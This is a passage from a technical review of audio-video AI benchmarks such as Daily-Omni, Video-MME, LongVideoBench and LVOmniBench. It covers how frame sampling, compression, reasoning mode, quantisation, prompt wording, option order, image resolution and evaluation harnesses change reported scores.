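The way the pipeline corrected its sound descriptions might also mean that some questions that seem to be about sound can be answered without it. If a model labels an unclear noise as a slamming door because the door is visible, another model may be able to infer the same sound from silent video. Nobody has measured how often this happens in Daily-Omni.

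Li and colleagues also argue that automatic annotation limits a benchmark to the ability of the model that wrote the annotations, but this is only partly true. Gemini 2.0 Flash scores 67.8 on the questions it helped to create, well below the 84.6 of Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. Annotating was easier than answering because Gemini processed short segments, mostly with one input at a time. But no question could be about an event that Gemini missed in every pass, so the benchmark may have too few questions about sounds that are hard to notice.

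### Best scores so far

| Benchmark | Best score | Model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldSense | 65.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hong and colleagues, undated leaderboard |
| Daily-Omni | 84.6 | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Lin and colleagues, September 2026 |
| OmniVideoBench | 66.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Lin and colleagues, September 2026 |
| JointAVBench | 74.1 | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Lin and colleagues, September 2026 |

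Current models can probably score higher than most of these figures. The WorldSense leaderboard depends on developers e-mailing to ask for inclusion, and its top model dates from 2025. The OmniVideoBench comparison omits Gemini 3.7 Flash, which beats Gemini 3.5 Flash on Lin and colleagues' own benchmark. People scored 82.7% on OmniVideoBench.

Small differences between published scores mean little. Li and colleagues report 61.8 for Gemini 3 Pro on OmniVideoBench, while Lin and colleagues report 55.5. The *JointAVBench* project page gives 56.2 as the benchmark's best result, while the conference abstract gives 62.6. Several members of Lin's team also work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, so an independent test of the Daily-Omni record of 84.6 would be useful. Even without that test, the top score in Daily-Omni's public table, 74.5 for NVIDIA's model, is not the best known score.

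## Long video and the sampling of frames

"Long" has no fixed meaning in video tests. NVIDIA lists its WorldSense and Daily-Omni results under "long audio-video comprehension", although WorldSense clips last 141 seconds on average and Daily-Omni clips a minute at most. NVIDIA itself counts videos under two minutes as short when describing its training data. *Video-MME* (Fu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses the same two-minute limit for short videos and calls a video long if it lasts 30 to 60 minutes. *LVBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) also sets the minimum for a long video at 30 minutes. According to *LVOmniBench* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the longest WorldSense clip lasts about 11 minutes, so neither WorldSense nor Daily-Omni contains a long video by these definitions.

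Length matters because a model can receive nearly everything in a one-minute clip but only a small part of an hour-long recording.

### What falls between the frames

Uniform sampling takes a fixed number of frames at equal intervals. With *N* frames from a video of *T* seconds, the interval is *T*/*N*, so 128 frames from an hour-long video are about 28 seconds apart. If an event lasts *d* seconds and *d* is shorter than the interval, the chance that a frame shows it is

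*P* = *dN*/*T*.

With 128 frames, the model has a 7% chance of seeing a two-second event. If a question depends on two such events at unrelated times, the chance of seeing both is 0.5%. Doubling the frames to 256 raises these chances to 14% and 2%.

| Benchmark | Length of video | Interval with 128 frames | Chance of catching a two-second event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily-Omni | 60 seconds (maximum) | 0.5 seconds | 100% |
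| WorldSense | 141 seconds (average) | 1.1 seconds | 100% |
| LongVideoBench | 7.9 minutes (average) | 3.7 seconds | 54% |
| Video-MME | 17 minutes (average) | 8.0 seconds | 25% |
| LVOmniBench | 34 minutes (average) | 16 seconds | 12% |
| LVBench | 68 minutes (average) | 32 seconds | 6% |

One sampled frame of an event may not be enough to identify it. For example, a single frame of a hand on a door handle doesn't show whether the door is opening or closing.

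The alternative is to take a fixed number of frames per second, which *Visual Context Window Extension* (2024) distinguishes from uniform sampling. The interval between frames is then the same for every video, but the number of tokens grows with the video's length. At one frame per second and 256 tokens per frame, an hour of video takes about 920,000 tokens. Testers therefore often set a maximum number of frames, which again widens the intervals for videos that would exceed it.

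### Relevant frames, compressed frames and subtitles

Another way to use a limited number of frames is to pick those that seem relevant to the question. *Q-Frame* (2025) and *QCA* (2026) describe selectors that do this, much as a retriever picks pages from a document. They work best when the question describes what the right frame looks like. A question about what a woman did after leaving a shop is harder, because the frames that show the answer may not resemble anything in the question. *Q-Frame* lists the lack of explicit modelling of time among its limitations. When a selector is used, the score reflects both the selector and the model, as it does with a retriever.

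Token compression keeps more frames but uses fewer tokens for each. Besides merging pairs of frames, NVIDIA's model has an optional second step, Efficient Video Sampling, which removes parts of the picture that barely change. The software compares each position in a merged pair of frames with the same position in the previous pair. It then discards a set share of the tokens, starting with those that changed least, but keeps the first pair complete. A 512-frame video takes about 141,000 tokens without compression, 75,000 after merging, and 42,000 if the second step also removes half of the remaining video tokens. The delay before the model starts to reply falls from 8.0 to 5.3 seconds.

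NVIDIA measured how much the second step costs in accuracy. These results are for 256 frames, with merging switched on throughout:

| Video tokens removed | Daily-Omni | WorldSense | Video-MME | LongVideoBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 54.4 | 70.7 | 67.2 |
| 70% | 73.8 | 53.8 | 70.3 | 65.4 |
| 90% | 71.7 | 52.9 | 68.3 | 61.0 |
| 95% | 69.3 | 51.9 | 66.3 | 57.9 |

Cutting video tokens lowers scores most on LongVideoBench, probably because its questions concern small details. On Daily-Omni, the model still scores 69.3 with a twentieth of the video tokens, because it keeps the complete soundtrack. Many Daily-Omni questions evidently need little visual detail.

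Subtitles add relatively few tokens to the input. Those for a long Video-MME video contain about 6,500 words, or roughly 8,700 tokens, as many as 34 frames at 256 tokens each. They can cover the whole recording, but testers don't always supply them in full. For most models, Fu and colleagues included only the subtitles shown at the sampled frames, so GPT-4V received ten frames and ten subtitles. Gemini 1.5 Pro received all the subtitles.

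### How much of a video the questions need

| Benchmark | Videos | Questions | Evidence needed for a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 900 | 2,700 | Median of 26 seconds for short videos, 2.7 minutes for medium and 14.8 minutes for long |
| LongVideoBench | 3,763 | 6,678 | One moment or several |
| LVBench | 103 | 1,549 | From under 30 seconds to over 5 minutes |
| LVOmniBench | 275 | 1,014 | Both sound and picture; no published lengths |

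For Video-MME, annotators watched YouTube videos in full and wrote three questions about each, with four answer options per question. The videos are split equally into short, medium (4 to 15 minutes) and long groups. For a sample of 90 videos, other annotators measured the certificate length, which is the total length of the sub-clips a person must see to be convinced that the answer is right. In each group, the median certificate length was between 29% and 37% of the average video length.

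This suggests that uniform sampling should work fairly well on Video-MME. With 128 frames from a 40-minute video, about 48 would fall within the 15 minutes of evidence. But a model can often choose the right option with much less evidence than a person needs to be sure of it. These are scores on the long videos from 2024:

| Model | Frames | Without subtitles | With subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Max | 4 | 48.9 | 47.0 |
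| GPT-4V | 10 | 53.5 | 56.9 |
| GPT-4o | 384 | 65.3 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | One every 2 seconds | 67.4 | 77.4 |

Qwen-VL-Max was given one frame for every ten minutes of video and still scored nearly twice the chance level of 25%. The setting or topic may be enough to rule out some options, and the wording of the question may help too. Subtitles raised Gemini's score by 10.0 points on long videos but by only 2.8 on short ones.

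Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to make such shortcuts harder in *LongVideoBench*. Each question first describes a moment in the video and then asks about a detail. One describes a woman in a red top coming down a rocky hill and asks what has changed about her backpack. The options are a dark red, white or dark blue jacket now hanging on it, or no change. About half of the questions involve a single moment, and the rest require the model to connect several. Annotators marked the relevant frames, and reviewers found problems in 20% of the annotations, which the team then revised.

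In about 41% of LongVideoBench questions, a subtitle helps identify the moment the question refers to or forms part of the answer, so leaving out the subtitles changes the task. An omni-modal model can't always use the audio instead, because most videos in the longest validation group have no audio track, according to *Hierarchical Long Video Understanding with Audiovisual Entity Cohesion and Agentic Search* (2026).

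LVBench has the longest recordings. Its videos had to contain at least one significant event every five minutes on average and show all critical information visually, so that models without audio input could be tested. The questions cover six abilities, including locating events in time, summarising and retrieving details. For each question, annotators marked the shortest segment that contains the answer. *WorldMM* (2025) groups the questions by the length of this segment, and the shortest group covers segments of under 30 seconds. Such a segment is less than 0.8% of an average LVBench video, and if a model samples 128 frames, the whole segment can fall between two of them.

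### When more frames help

The cleanest test gives the same model different numbers of frames. Wu and colleagues did this on the LongVideoBench validation set. The table shows accuracy on videos of 15 to 60 minutes, which average 23 minutes:

| Frames | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0 | 35.8 | 38.5 |
| 4 | 40.3 | 39.0 | 41.3 |
| 16 | 52.2 | 44.0 | 42.7 |
| 64 | 55.8 | 50.9 | 21.2 |
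| 256 | 60.9 | 58.6 | – |

GPT-4o and Gemini were still improving at 256 frames, when the frames were about 5.5 seconds apart. On EgoSchema, an older benchmark of three-minute videos, Gemini gained only 2.5 points between 16 and 150 frames. The open model Idefics2 did much worse with 64 frames than with one, although all 64 fit in its context window. Adding frames can therefore hurt a model that doesn't handle many images well. To allow for this, the official *LongVideoBench* leaderboard uses either the number of frames at which each model did best or the number its developers recommend, and prints that number beside the model's name.

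Models also did worse when the relevant moment was near the beginning or middle of a long video than when it was near the end, so supplying the right frame doesn't guarantee that a model will use it.

Wu and colleagues also tested frames and subtitles separately. Across all video lengths, GPT-4o scored 44.6 with subtitles alone, 60.6 with frames alone and 66.7 with both. Adding subtitles to the frames raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score only from 62.9 to 63.9. The gain was small even though many questions refer to subtitles, which suggests that the model often failed to connect the text with the pictures.

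On LVBench, Wang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Seed1.5-VL and Qwen2.5-VL-72B with 0, 1, 4, 8 and 50 frames, and with one frame per second. With no frames, all three scored close to chance. Accuracy rose modestly from one to eight frames and sharply from 50 frames to one frame per second. In an average LVBench video, 50 frames are 82 seconds apart, so many of the marked segments must have fallen between them.

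In NVIDIA's 2026 test, extra frames made little difference on short clips. Without compression, doubling the number of frames from 128 to 256 moved the Daily-Omni score from 74.74 to 74.77 and the WorldSense score from 54.8 to 54.5. In a 60-second clip, 128 frames are already less than half a second apart, so more frames add little. With frame merging, the same doubling raised LongVideoBench from 66.3 to 67.2 and Video-MME from 68.7 to 70.7. But without compression, Video-MME gained only 0.6 points, so the benefit is uncertain even on that benchmark.

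### Half an hour of sound and picture in LVOmniBench

LVOmniBench better fits NVIDIA's phrase "long audio-video comprehension". Tao and colleagues collected more than 3,000 YouTube videos of 10 to 90 minutes and kept 275 with enough happening in both sound and picture. The videos cover entertainment, everyday life, cooking and crafts, recordings of events, and film and television.

Annotators wrote over 1,500 multiple-choice questions, each with four options of similar length. They had to draw the wrong options from the video and avoid timestamps where possible, because timestamps show a model where to look. One question requires the model to work out from the soundtrack who Toby is, find him in the picture and then count objects. The team ran a Gemini model on the text, sound and picture separately, and annotators revised or deleted questions that it could answer from one of them alone.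 Of the 1,014 remaining questions, 763 depend on speech, 137 on music and 114 on other sounds. The team rated 314 as easy, 441 as medium and 259 as hard, based partly on how much of the video each question spans.

| Model | Input | Frames | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Both | 1 per second | 79.3 | 68.1 | 45.0 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Both | 1 per second | 76.6 | 63.0 | 31.0 | 59.0 |
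| Gemini 3 Flash | Picture | 1 per second | 55.6 | 49.3 | 30.6 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Picture | 768 | 42.9 | 35.2 | 30.1 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | Both | 768 | 41.0 | 36.3 | 28.6 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Picture | 768 | 37.1 | 36.5 | 32.1 | 35.6 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Both | 64 | 43.4 | 34.1 | 25.1 | 34.8 |
| Ming-Flash-Omni 2.0 | Both | Not stated | 41.3 | 32.9 | 29.3 | 34.6 |
| video-SALMONN 2+ 7B | Both | 768 | 40.9 | 30.2 | 26.7 | 32.7 |
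| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Both | 768 | 37.7 | 29.9 | 28.3 | 32.0 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | Both | 16 | 27.0 | 26.8 | 28.2 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Sound | – | 27.0 | 25.2 | 21.2 | 24.7 |

The older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 42.9 overall. The best open omni-modal model, Qwen3-Omni, scored slightly lower than Qwen3-VL-30B, which has no audio input. The open models MiniCPM-o and Qwen3-Omni scored only one point apart, although MiniCPM-o received one frame every 32 seconds of an average video and Qwen3-Omni received one every 2.7 seconds.

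Tao and colleagues then tested whether the models could use the soundtrack. They compared silent video with video plus a transcript made by Gemini 2.5, and with video plus the original sound:

| Model | Silent video | With transcript | With sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.2 | 52.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 35.1 | 42.2 | 35.8 |
| Ming-Flash-Omni 2.0 | 33.6 | 40.5 | 34.6 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 33.1 | 32.3 | 34.8 |

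Qwen3-Omni gains ten times as much from the transcript as from the sound. It can use the words when it receives them as text, so its main problem seems to be extracting them from a long recording. Gemini 3 Flash does better with the original sound, which also carries music and tone of voice. The size of its gain is somewhat uncertain, because the team had used a Gemini model to remove questions that could be answered from the picture alone. On the hard questions, sound improved its score by only 0.4 points.

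Gemini 3 Flash was weakest on music (43.8%) and counting (45.5%), and strongest on questions about people (71.6%). Tao and colleagues examined 153 of its errors by hand. They attributed 34% to misperceiving sounds or images, 23.5% to faulty reasoning, 19.6% to looking at the wrong part of the video and 19% to failing to connect sound with picture. Most of the perception errors involved sound.

NVIDIA's report gives no score for LVOmniBench. The company trained its model on at most 256 frames per video and on audio of up to 20 minutes, which is shorter than the average LVOmniBench recording. The model's context window can hold over five hours of audio, but this doesn't show that the model can understand that much.

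### The 2026 revision of Video-MME

*Video-MME-v2* (2026) has harder questions than the original but shorter videos. Its 800 videos average 10.4 minutes, and 99% last less than 20. More than 80% date from 2025 or later, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. Each video has four related questions with eight options each, so random guessing would answer 12.5% of individual questions correctly on average. The questions range from recognising objects to following events over time and reasoning about plots or physical effects.

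The scoring rule depends on the type of group. Some groups test one ability in several ways, for example with questions about the order of exercises in a fitness video and the order of movements within one exercise. With *N* correct answers, such a group scores (*N*/4)², so three correct answers earn 56% instead of 75%. Other groups follow a chain of reasoning, for example from the signs of a character's death to the discovery that the character faked it. In these groups, only the correct answers before the first error count.

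Gemini 3 Pro leads the published results with 49.4, compared with 90.7 for people, although it answers 66.1% of the individual questions correctly. The Video-MME team takes this drop as evidence that the model is inconsistent across related questions. But squaring lowers the score of any imperfect model. If a model answers each question correctly with probability *p* and its errors are unrelated, its expected score on the squared groups is

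*S* = *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/4.

| | Accuracy on all questions | Expected score if errors are unrelated | Actual score on squared groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.9 | 91.3 | 91.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.1 | 49.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5 | 55.6 | 37.1 | 37.4 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 24.0 | 10.3 | 9.9 |

The actual scores are so close to the expected ones that the drop is weak evidence about consistency. The new scale mainly widens the differences between strong models and lowers the score from guessing, since random answers would earn about 4% on these groups.

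The results also include several Qwen3.5 models with both 64 and 512 frames. These are their scores in reasoning mode without subtitles:

| Model | 64 frames | 512 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20.7 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 16.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 15.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.7 | 19.5 |

The smallest model in the table comes last with 64 frames but ties for second place with 512. On the main leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro received one frame per second, or about 620 for an average video, while GPT-5 received 50. Some of Gemini's 12-point lead may therefore come from the larger input.

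### Recent scores and partial tests

The table lists recent published scores. The first two come from NVIDIA's report, which compares only a few models. Newer models would probably score higher on all five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Score | Model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME, without subtitles | 77.0 | Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash | – |
| LongVideoBench | 67.9 | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | – |
| LVBench | 67.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.4 |
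| LVOmniBench | 65.8 | Gemini 3 Pro | – |
| Video-MME-v2, with sound | 49.4 | Gemini 3 Pro | 90.7 |

NVIDIA's model scores 72.2 on Video-MME in reasoning mode, less than the 75.0 that Gemini 1.5 Pro reached in 2024 with many more frames.

Some researchers report results for only the longest videos. *Finding the Right Evidence* (2026), for example, uses the 900 questions about long videos in Video-MME and 564 of the 6,678 questions in LongVideoBench. GPT-4o's original Video-MME score without subtitles was 71.9 on the full set but 65.3 on the long videos. A reader who doesn't notice which videos were used could mistake this gap for a difference between models.

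## How prompts, input limits and reasoning settings change scores

The tester chooses the prompt, image resolution, number of video frames, reply limit and reasoning mode. These choices can move a model's score by ten points or more and change which model ranks first, even though the questions and reference answers stay the same.

### Reasoning mode

NVIDIA tested Nemotron 3 Nano Omni and its predecessor, Nemotron Nano V2 VL, with reasoning mode off and on:

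| Benchmark | Content | New model, off | New model, on | Predecessor, off | Predecessor, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCR-Reasoning | Problems about images with much text | 22.2 | 54.1 | 21.0 | 33.9 |
| MMMU | Exam questions with images | 55.2 | 70.8 | 55.3 | 67.8 |
| MMLongBench-Doc | Long documents | 46.1 | 57.5 | 32.1 | 38.0 |
| OCRBench v2, English | Text in single images | 65.8 | 67.0 | 62.0 | 54.8 |
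| ChartQA | Charts | 89.9 | 90.3 | 89.8 | 84.9 |
| TextVQA | Text in photographs | 85.1 | 81.0 | 85.4 | 76.1 |

Reasoning helps most with questions that take several steps. If a model has to find two figures in a long report and subtract one from the other, it helps to write both down first. A typical TextVQA question only requires the model to read a few words in a photograph, so reasoning helps little. A longer reply also gives the model more chances to abandon a correct reading or to word the answer differently from the reference answer.

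NVIDIA does not explain the drop on TextVQA, but format errors are a plausible cause. NVIDIA reports that replies with extra reasoning blocks or several final answers were common after the training stage before reinforcement learning, so it gave such replies partial credit during reinforcement learning.

Turning reasoning on or off also changes rankings. On MMLongBench-Doc, NVIDIA's new model scores below Qwen3-Omni's 49.5 with reasoning off and above it with reasoning on. On TextVQA, the new model scores above Qwen3-Omni's 81.7 with reasoning off and below it with reasoning on. The new model's lead over its predecessor on English OCRBench v2 is 3.8 points with reasoning off and 12.2 with it on. On Daily-Omni and WorldSense, reasoning changes the new model's score by less than half a point.

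A developer can choose the higher-scoring reasoning mode for each benchmark. NVIDIA reports its VoiceBench score with reasoning on and its MMAU score with reasoning off. MMAU tests models on speech, music and other sounds. Someone who uses one mode for all tasks will not match all the reported scores.

### Truncated and unreadable replies

A reply that reaches the length limit before it gives an answer gets no credit. This can happen when a model in reasoning mode repeats the same step until it runs out of tokens.

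NVIDIA ran several benchmarks with and without its cap of about 13,000 reasoning tokens, which leaves room for an answer within the total limit. The cap raised scores from 54.5 to 56.8 on MMLongBench-Doc, from 80.3 to 82.8 on the mathematics test MathVista, and from 67.5 to 70.3 on Video-MME. It made almost no difference on DocVQA, where most questions need little reasoning. NVIDIA suggests that the cap ended loops and cut off unnecessary reasoning on easy problems, but it does not report how many replies had either problem.

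The cap on reasoning can change the model's Video-MME score. The model scored 70.8 with reasoning off and 70.3 with capped reasoning, while reasoning without a cap seems to lower the score to about three points below the result with reasoning off. In NVIDIA's main results, however, the model scored 72.2 with reasoning on, so reasoning seems to help there. That score is also higher than the one with the cap, so some other setting may have differed between the two runs.

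The harness can cut off a reply even after the model has finished it. By default, VLMEvalKit, which NVIDIA used, saves replies in spreadsheet files whose cells hold at most 32,767 characters, or roughly 8,000 tokens of English. A reply with 13,000 tokens of reasoning would lose its end, including the answer. Since September 2025, testers have been able to choose another file format and to separate the reasoning from the answer before grading. Neither is the default, so two runs of the same VLMEvalKit version can still treat long replies differently.

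A complete reply also scores zero if the harness cannot extract the answer from it. One model in *Learning to Look* (2026) scored 8.9% on MMMU under VLMEvalKit's default extraction rules, far below the chance level of 25% for four options. More flexible rules raised its score to 55.1% on the same saved replies. *PARC* (2025) describes a version of CogVLM that seemed weaker than the other versions because its replies resembled none of the answer options. It did about as well as they did when the researchers instead took the option it gave the highest probability as its answer.

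### Four-bit weights

Quantisation saves memory by storing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with fewer bits. It shrinks NVIDIA's model from 61.5 to 20.9 gigabytes, mainly by storing most weights in four bits instead of 16.

The four-bit format has only 15 values, ranging from −6 to 6. Each group of 16 weights shares a scale factor that fits this range to the size of the weights. If the factor is 0.01, the software rounds a weight of 0.034 to 0.03, because the next value up is 0.04. Such errors usually matter little, but they can reverse the order of two tokens that had almost the same probability.

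NVIDIA published two comparisons of the 16-bit and four-bit versions, both with reasoning off. The first, part of its study of video compression, averages three runs, and the figures here are for 128 frames without compression. The second covers a wider range of benchmarks.

| Benchmark | First comparison, 16-bit | First comparison, four-bit | Second comparison, 16-bit | Second comparison, four-bit |
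|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily-Omni | 74.7 | 71.7 | 74.5 | 74.2 |
| WorldSense | 54.8 | 53.3 | 55.2 | 54.6 |
| Video-MME | 69.1 | 69.2 | 70.8 | 69.6 |

The loss on Daily-Omni is 3.0 points in one comparison and 0.3 in the other. NVIDIA does not explain the difference. Random variation between runs is unlikely to be the cause, because the first comparison has eight four-bit results for Daily-Omni, with various frame counts and compression settings, and all of them lie between 70.4 and 71.8. NVIDIA may have used different versions of the four-bit model or different software settings.

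The discrepancy affects rankings. Qwen3-Omni scores 73.6 on Daily-Omni in reasoning mode, which is above the four-bit model's score in the first comparison and below it in the second. In the second comparison, quantisation lowers the average score over 11 benchmarks by only 0.4 points, so it is probably a minor concern for most uses. But NVIDIA's main results are for the 16-bit version, so it makes sense to test the four-bit version on the intended task before using it.

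### Prompt wording

In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) tested ten multimodal models with 61 prompts on three multiple-choice benchmarks. The questions, options and images stayed the same, while the prompts varied in length, layout, grammar and tone. Some prompts also gave the model a role or promised it a reward. Changing the prompt moved accuracy by up to 15%.

The simplest prompt told the model to answer directly with the letter of an option. The table compares it with the average over all prompts after removing the best and worst tenth, for the four-option version of MMMU-Pro, a harder variant of MMMU:

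| Model | Simplest prompt | Average over prompts |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-38B | 59.3 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.3 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4o | 53.5 | 57.8 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 49.5 | 47.8 |

With the simplest prompt, GPT-4o scores 5.8 points below InternVL2.5-38B. Averaged across the prompts, it is only 0.1 points behind and overtakes Gemini, probably because the simplest prompt leaves no room for reasoning. The two closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini, generally did better when the prompt let them reason first, while the open models did best with short, direct instructions. Complex layouts such as JSON lowered only the open models' scores.

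The 61 prompts include some that no serious tester would use. One, an instruction to act as a careless student, cut the closed models' accuracy by about half. The full range of scores therefore overstates how much ordinary differences in wording matter. The models also date from 2024, and current models with a built-in reasoning mode probably depend less on being prompted to reason.

### The order of answer options

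Some models favour a particular position in a list of options. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing the Order*, tested this with six models that accept audio. They moved the correct answer to position A in every question, then to B, C and D, and shuffled the other options. Accuracy varied by about five points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and the two Qwen2.5-Omni models, but by up to 24 for Phi-4-Multimodal, which often chose A and rarely chose D.

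A model's preference for a particular answer letter can raise or lower its score, depending on how often that letter is correct. In one set of 933 MMAU questions, the correct answer was A for 38.3% of questions and D for only 12.6%. A program that always chose A would score 38.3%, compared with 25% if the correct answers were spread evenly across the four options.

The team also asked each question in all 24 possible orders and took the model's most frequent answer. The table compares this vote with the original order on MMAU and on MMAR, another audio benchmark:

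| Model | MMAU, original | MMAU, vote | MMAR, original | MMAR, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.2 | 75.7 | 64.5 | 68.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 74.0 | 78.0 | 53.3 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 70.8 | 74.7 | 51.5 | 57.2 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 65.3 | 69.2 | 43.2 | 51.5 |
| Voxtral-Small-24B | 64.6 | 67.6 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 55.0 | 63.4 | 44.1 | 49.9 |

When a model's answer is chosen by a vote over all 24 orders of the answer options, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B overtakes Gemini on MMAU, and two other pairs change places on MMAR. Lin and colleagues regard the vote as the most reliable estimate of a model's ability. But voting also corrects occasional mistakes unrelated to the options' positions, so it probably overstates how well a model would do on a single attempt. Average accuracy over the 24 orders would remove the effect of position without correcting those other mistakes.

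Newer models are still sensitive to the order of answer options, at least on text. In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), shuffling 20 options changed 17.8% of the answers from Qwen3-8B and 11.0% of those from Gemma 4 12B. Rearranging only the options that a model had practically ruled out still changed 15.3% and 6.0%, respectively. Accuracy changes by less than these figures because some answers change from wrong to right. The problem may be hard to detect in the strongest models. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a study in which position bias in four commercial models was detectable only when accuracy was between about 60% and 95%.

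### Image resolution and compression

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Res-Bench*, took 1,200 questions about high-resolution images and made 12 versions of each image, with the longer side ranging from 112 to 1,344 pixels. They tested eight models, including these four:

| Model | 112 pixels | 448 pixels | 896 pixels | 1,344 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 36.2 | 53.2 | 59.8 | 59.9 |
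| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.0 | 57.1 | 59.6 | 59.5 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 51.0 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.0 | 51.5 | 53.7 | 53.8 |

Qwen2.5-VL ranks seventh of the eight models at the lowest resolution and first at the highest. It processes each image at its original resolution, while LLaVA-OneVision cuts large images into pieces and adds a thumbnail. Li and colleagues found that models that keep the original resolution generally scored higher on large images but lost more on small ones.

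Most of the improvement comes below about 900 pixels. *LENS* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 46.5% at 640 pixels to 48.1% at 1,280, and many models gained little beyond that.

An image resolution that works for photographs can be too low for documents, because dense print needs more detail. In *Context-Independent OCR with Multimodal LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash read isolated Japanese characters about as well as ordinary OCR software at 300 pixels per inch, but did worse than the software below 150. NVIDIA's highest resolution gives an A4 page about 188 pixels per inch, while the half a million pixels per page in the Qwen3-VL-8B experiments on MMLongBench-Doc give only about 72. The exact threshold depends on the size of the print.

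Small changes to an image can affect scores when the task depends on exact positions. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (Feng, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on questions about marked points in an image, such as which of two points is closer to the camera. On the BLINK benchmark, changing the markers from circles to squares moved InternVL3-8B from fourth place to eighth, and enlarging the labels moved it to third.

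The published scores are all multiples of 1/85, so this part of BLINK apparently has 85 questions. If so, InternVL3-8B's rise was one more correct answer, and its fall was 11 fewer. Feng and colleagues also compared markers on identical images from a much larger set, and for every model at least one marker style changed accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Chance in the choice of questions therefore does not fully explain the differences.

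Changing the strength of JPEG compression also reordered the models on BLINK, even at quality levels where people can hardly see a difference. On MME, a more conventional benchmark of images and general knowledge, the same changes caused only one swap in the ranking of the nine models. Benchmarks that require exact locations, including the text-spotting part of OCRBench v2, may therefore need stricter control of image files than those with questions about a picture's general content.

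### Temperature and repeated runs

A model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The temperature *T* determines how often it chooses a less likely one:

*q*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*),

where *p* is the original probability and *q* the probability after the adjustment. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the second appears in 40% of runs at a temperature of 1 and in 31% at 0.5. At a temperature of 0, the model always takes the first. Even then, replies can differ between runs, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can decide between two tokens with nearly equal probabilities.

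How much scores vary between repeated runs depends strongly on the size of the test. Ismithdeen and colleagues ran open models three times on the 1,500 questions of the benchmark MMStar and found a standard deviation of less than 0.3 points. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, reports variation of 1.7 to 4.2 points for five closed models over five runs with 210 questions. The order of the models did not change, but the average scores of the closest two were only 3.9 points apart, so a single run might not be enough to separate them.

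The two experiments indicate how much a score can vary by chance, but not whether a higher temperature raises or lowers the average, because neither compared different temperatures. In its text-only tests, NVIDIA used a temperature of 1.0 and averaged eight runs of a mathematics competition and four of a science test, but ran several other tests only once.

### Differences between harnesses

No published study seems to compare VLMEvalKit and lmms-eval directly on the same model and benchmark, but the maintainers of both projects warn that results can differ. The lmms-eval maintainers write that two teams testing the same model on the same benchmark "routinely report different results". The VLMEvalKit maintainers state that they do not aim to reproduce the exact figures in benchmark papers, partly because some benchmarks use a different evaluation method.

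The best-known case involves MMLU, a text benchmark of general knowledge. Researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, noticed conflicting MMLU scores for the same LLaMA model. In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, they traced the conflict to different implementations of the test, including the original code and versions from Stanford and the research group EleutherAI. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* puts the gap between nominally identical evaluations at up to 20 points. Multimodal tests add steps where programs can differ, such as resizing images and sampling frames, so there is little reason to expect their scores to agree more closely.

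Models run on the same harness may still be tested differently. VLMEvalKit uses the same prompt for every model by default but lets developers add prompts for their own models, as *MME-Survey* (2024) describes. Its code also changes over time. In August 2025, the maintainers began sending more replies to a language model for answer extraction, which slightly raised scores on multiple-choice benchmarks.

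The software that runs the model may also affect scores. In a forum thread titled *Using InternVL3 to perform OCR tasks yields worse results in vLLM*, a user reports that InternVL3 read text much worse in vLLM than in LMDeploy, a rival program, with settings as similar as possible. A reply attributes this to an earlier error in the model's chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The thread is weak evidence, but a faulty template would lower scores on every benchmark without producing an error message. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that the choice of company that hosts the model can also affect a score.

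### One protocol for all, or the best setting for each

*LMMs-Eval* (2024) argues for a fixed protocol because scores from separate scripts are not directly comparable. Such a protocol measures each model's performance under one set of conditions, including its ability to handle the required format. This helps someone who wants to swap models without changing the surrounding software. But no protocol is neutral, as shown by GPT-4o's results with the bare-letter prompt and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's results with the coordinate format in OCRBench v2.

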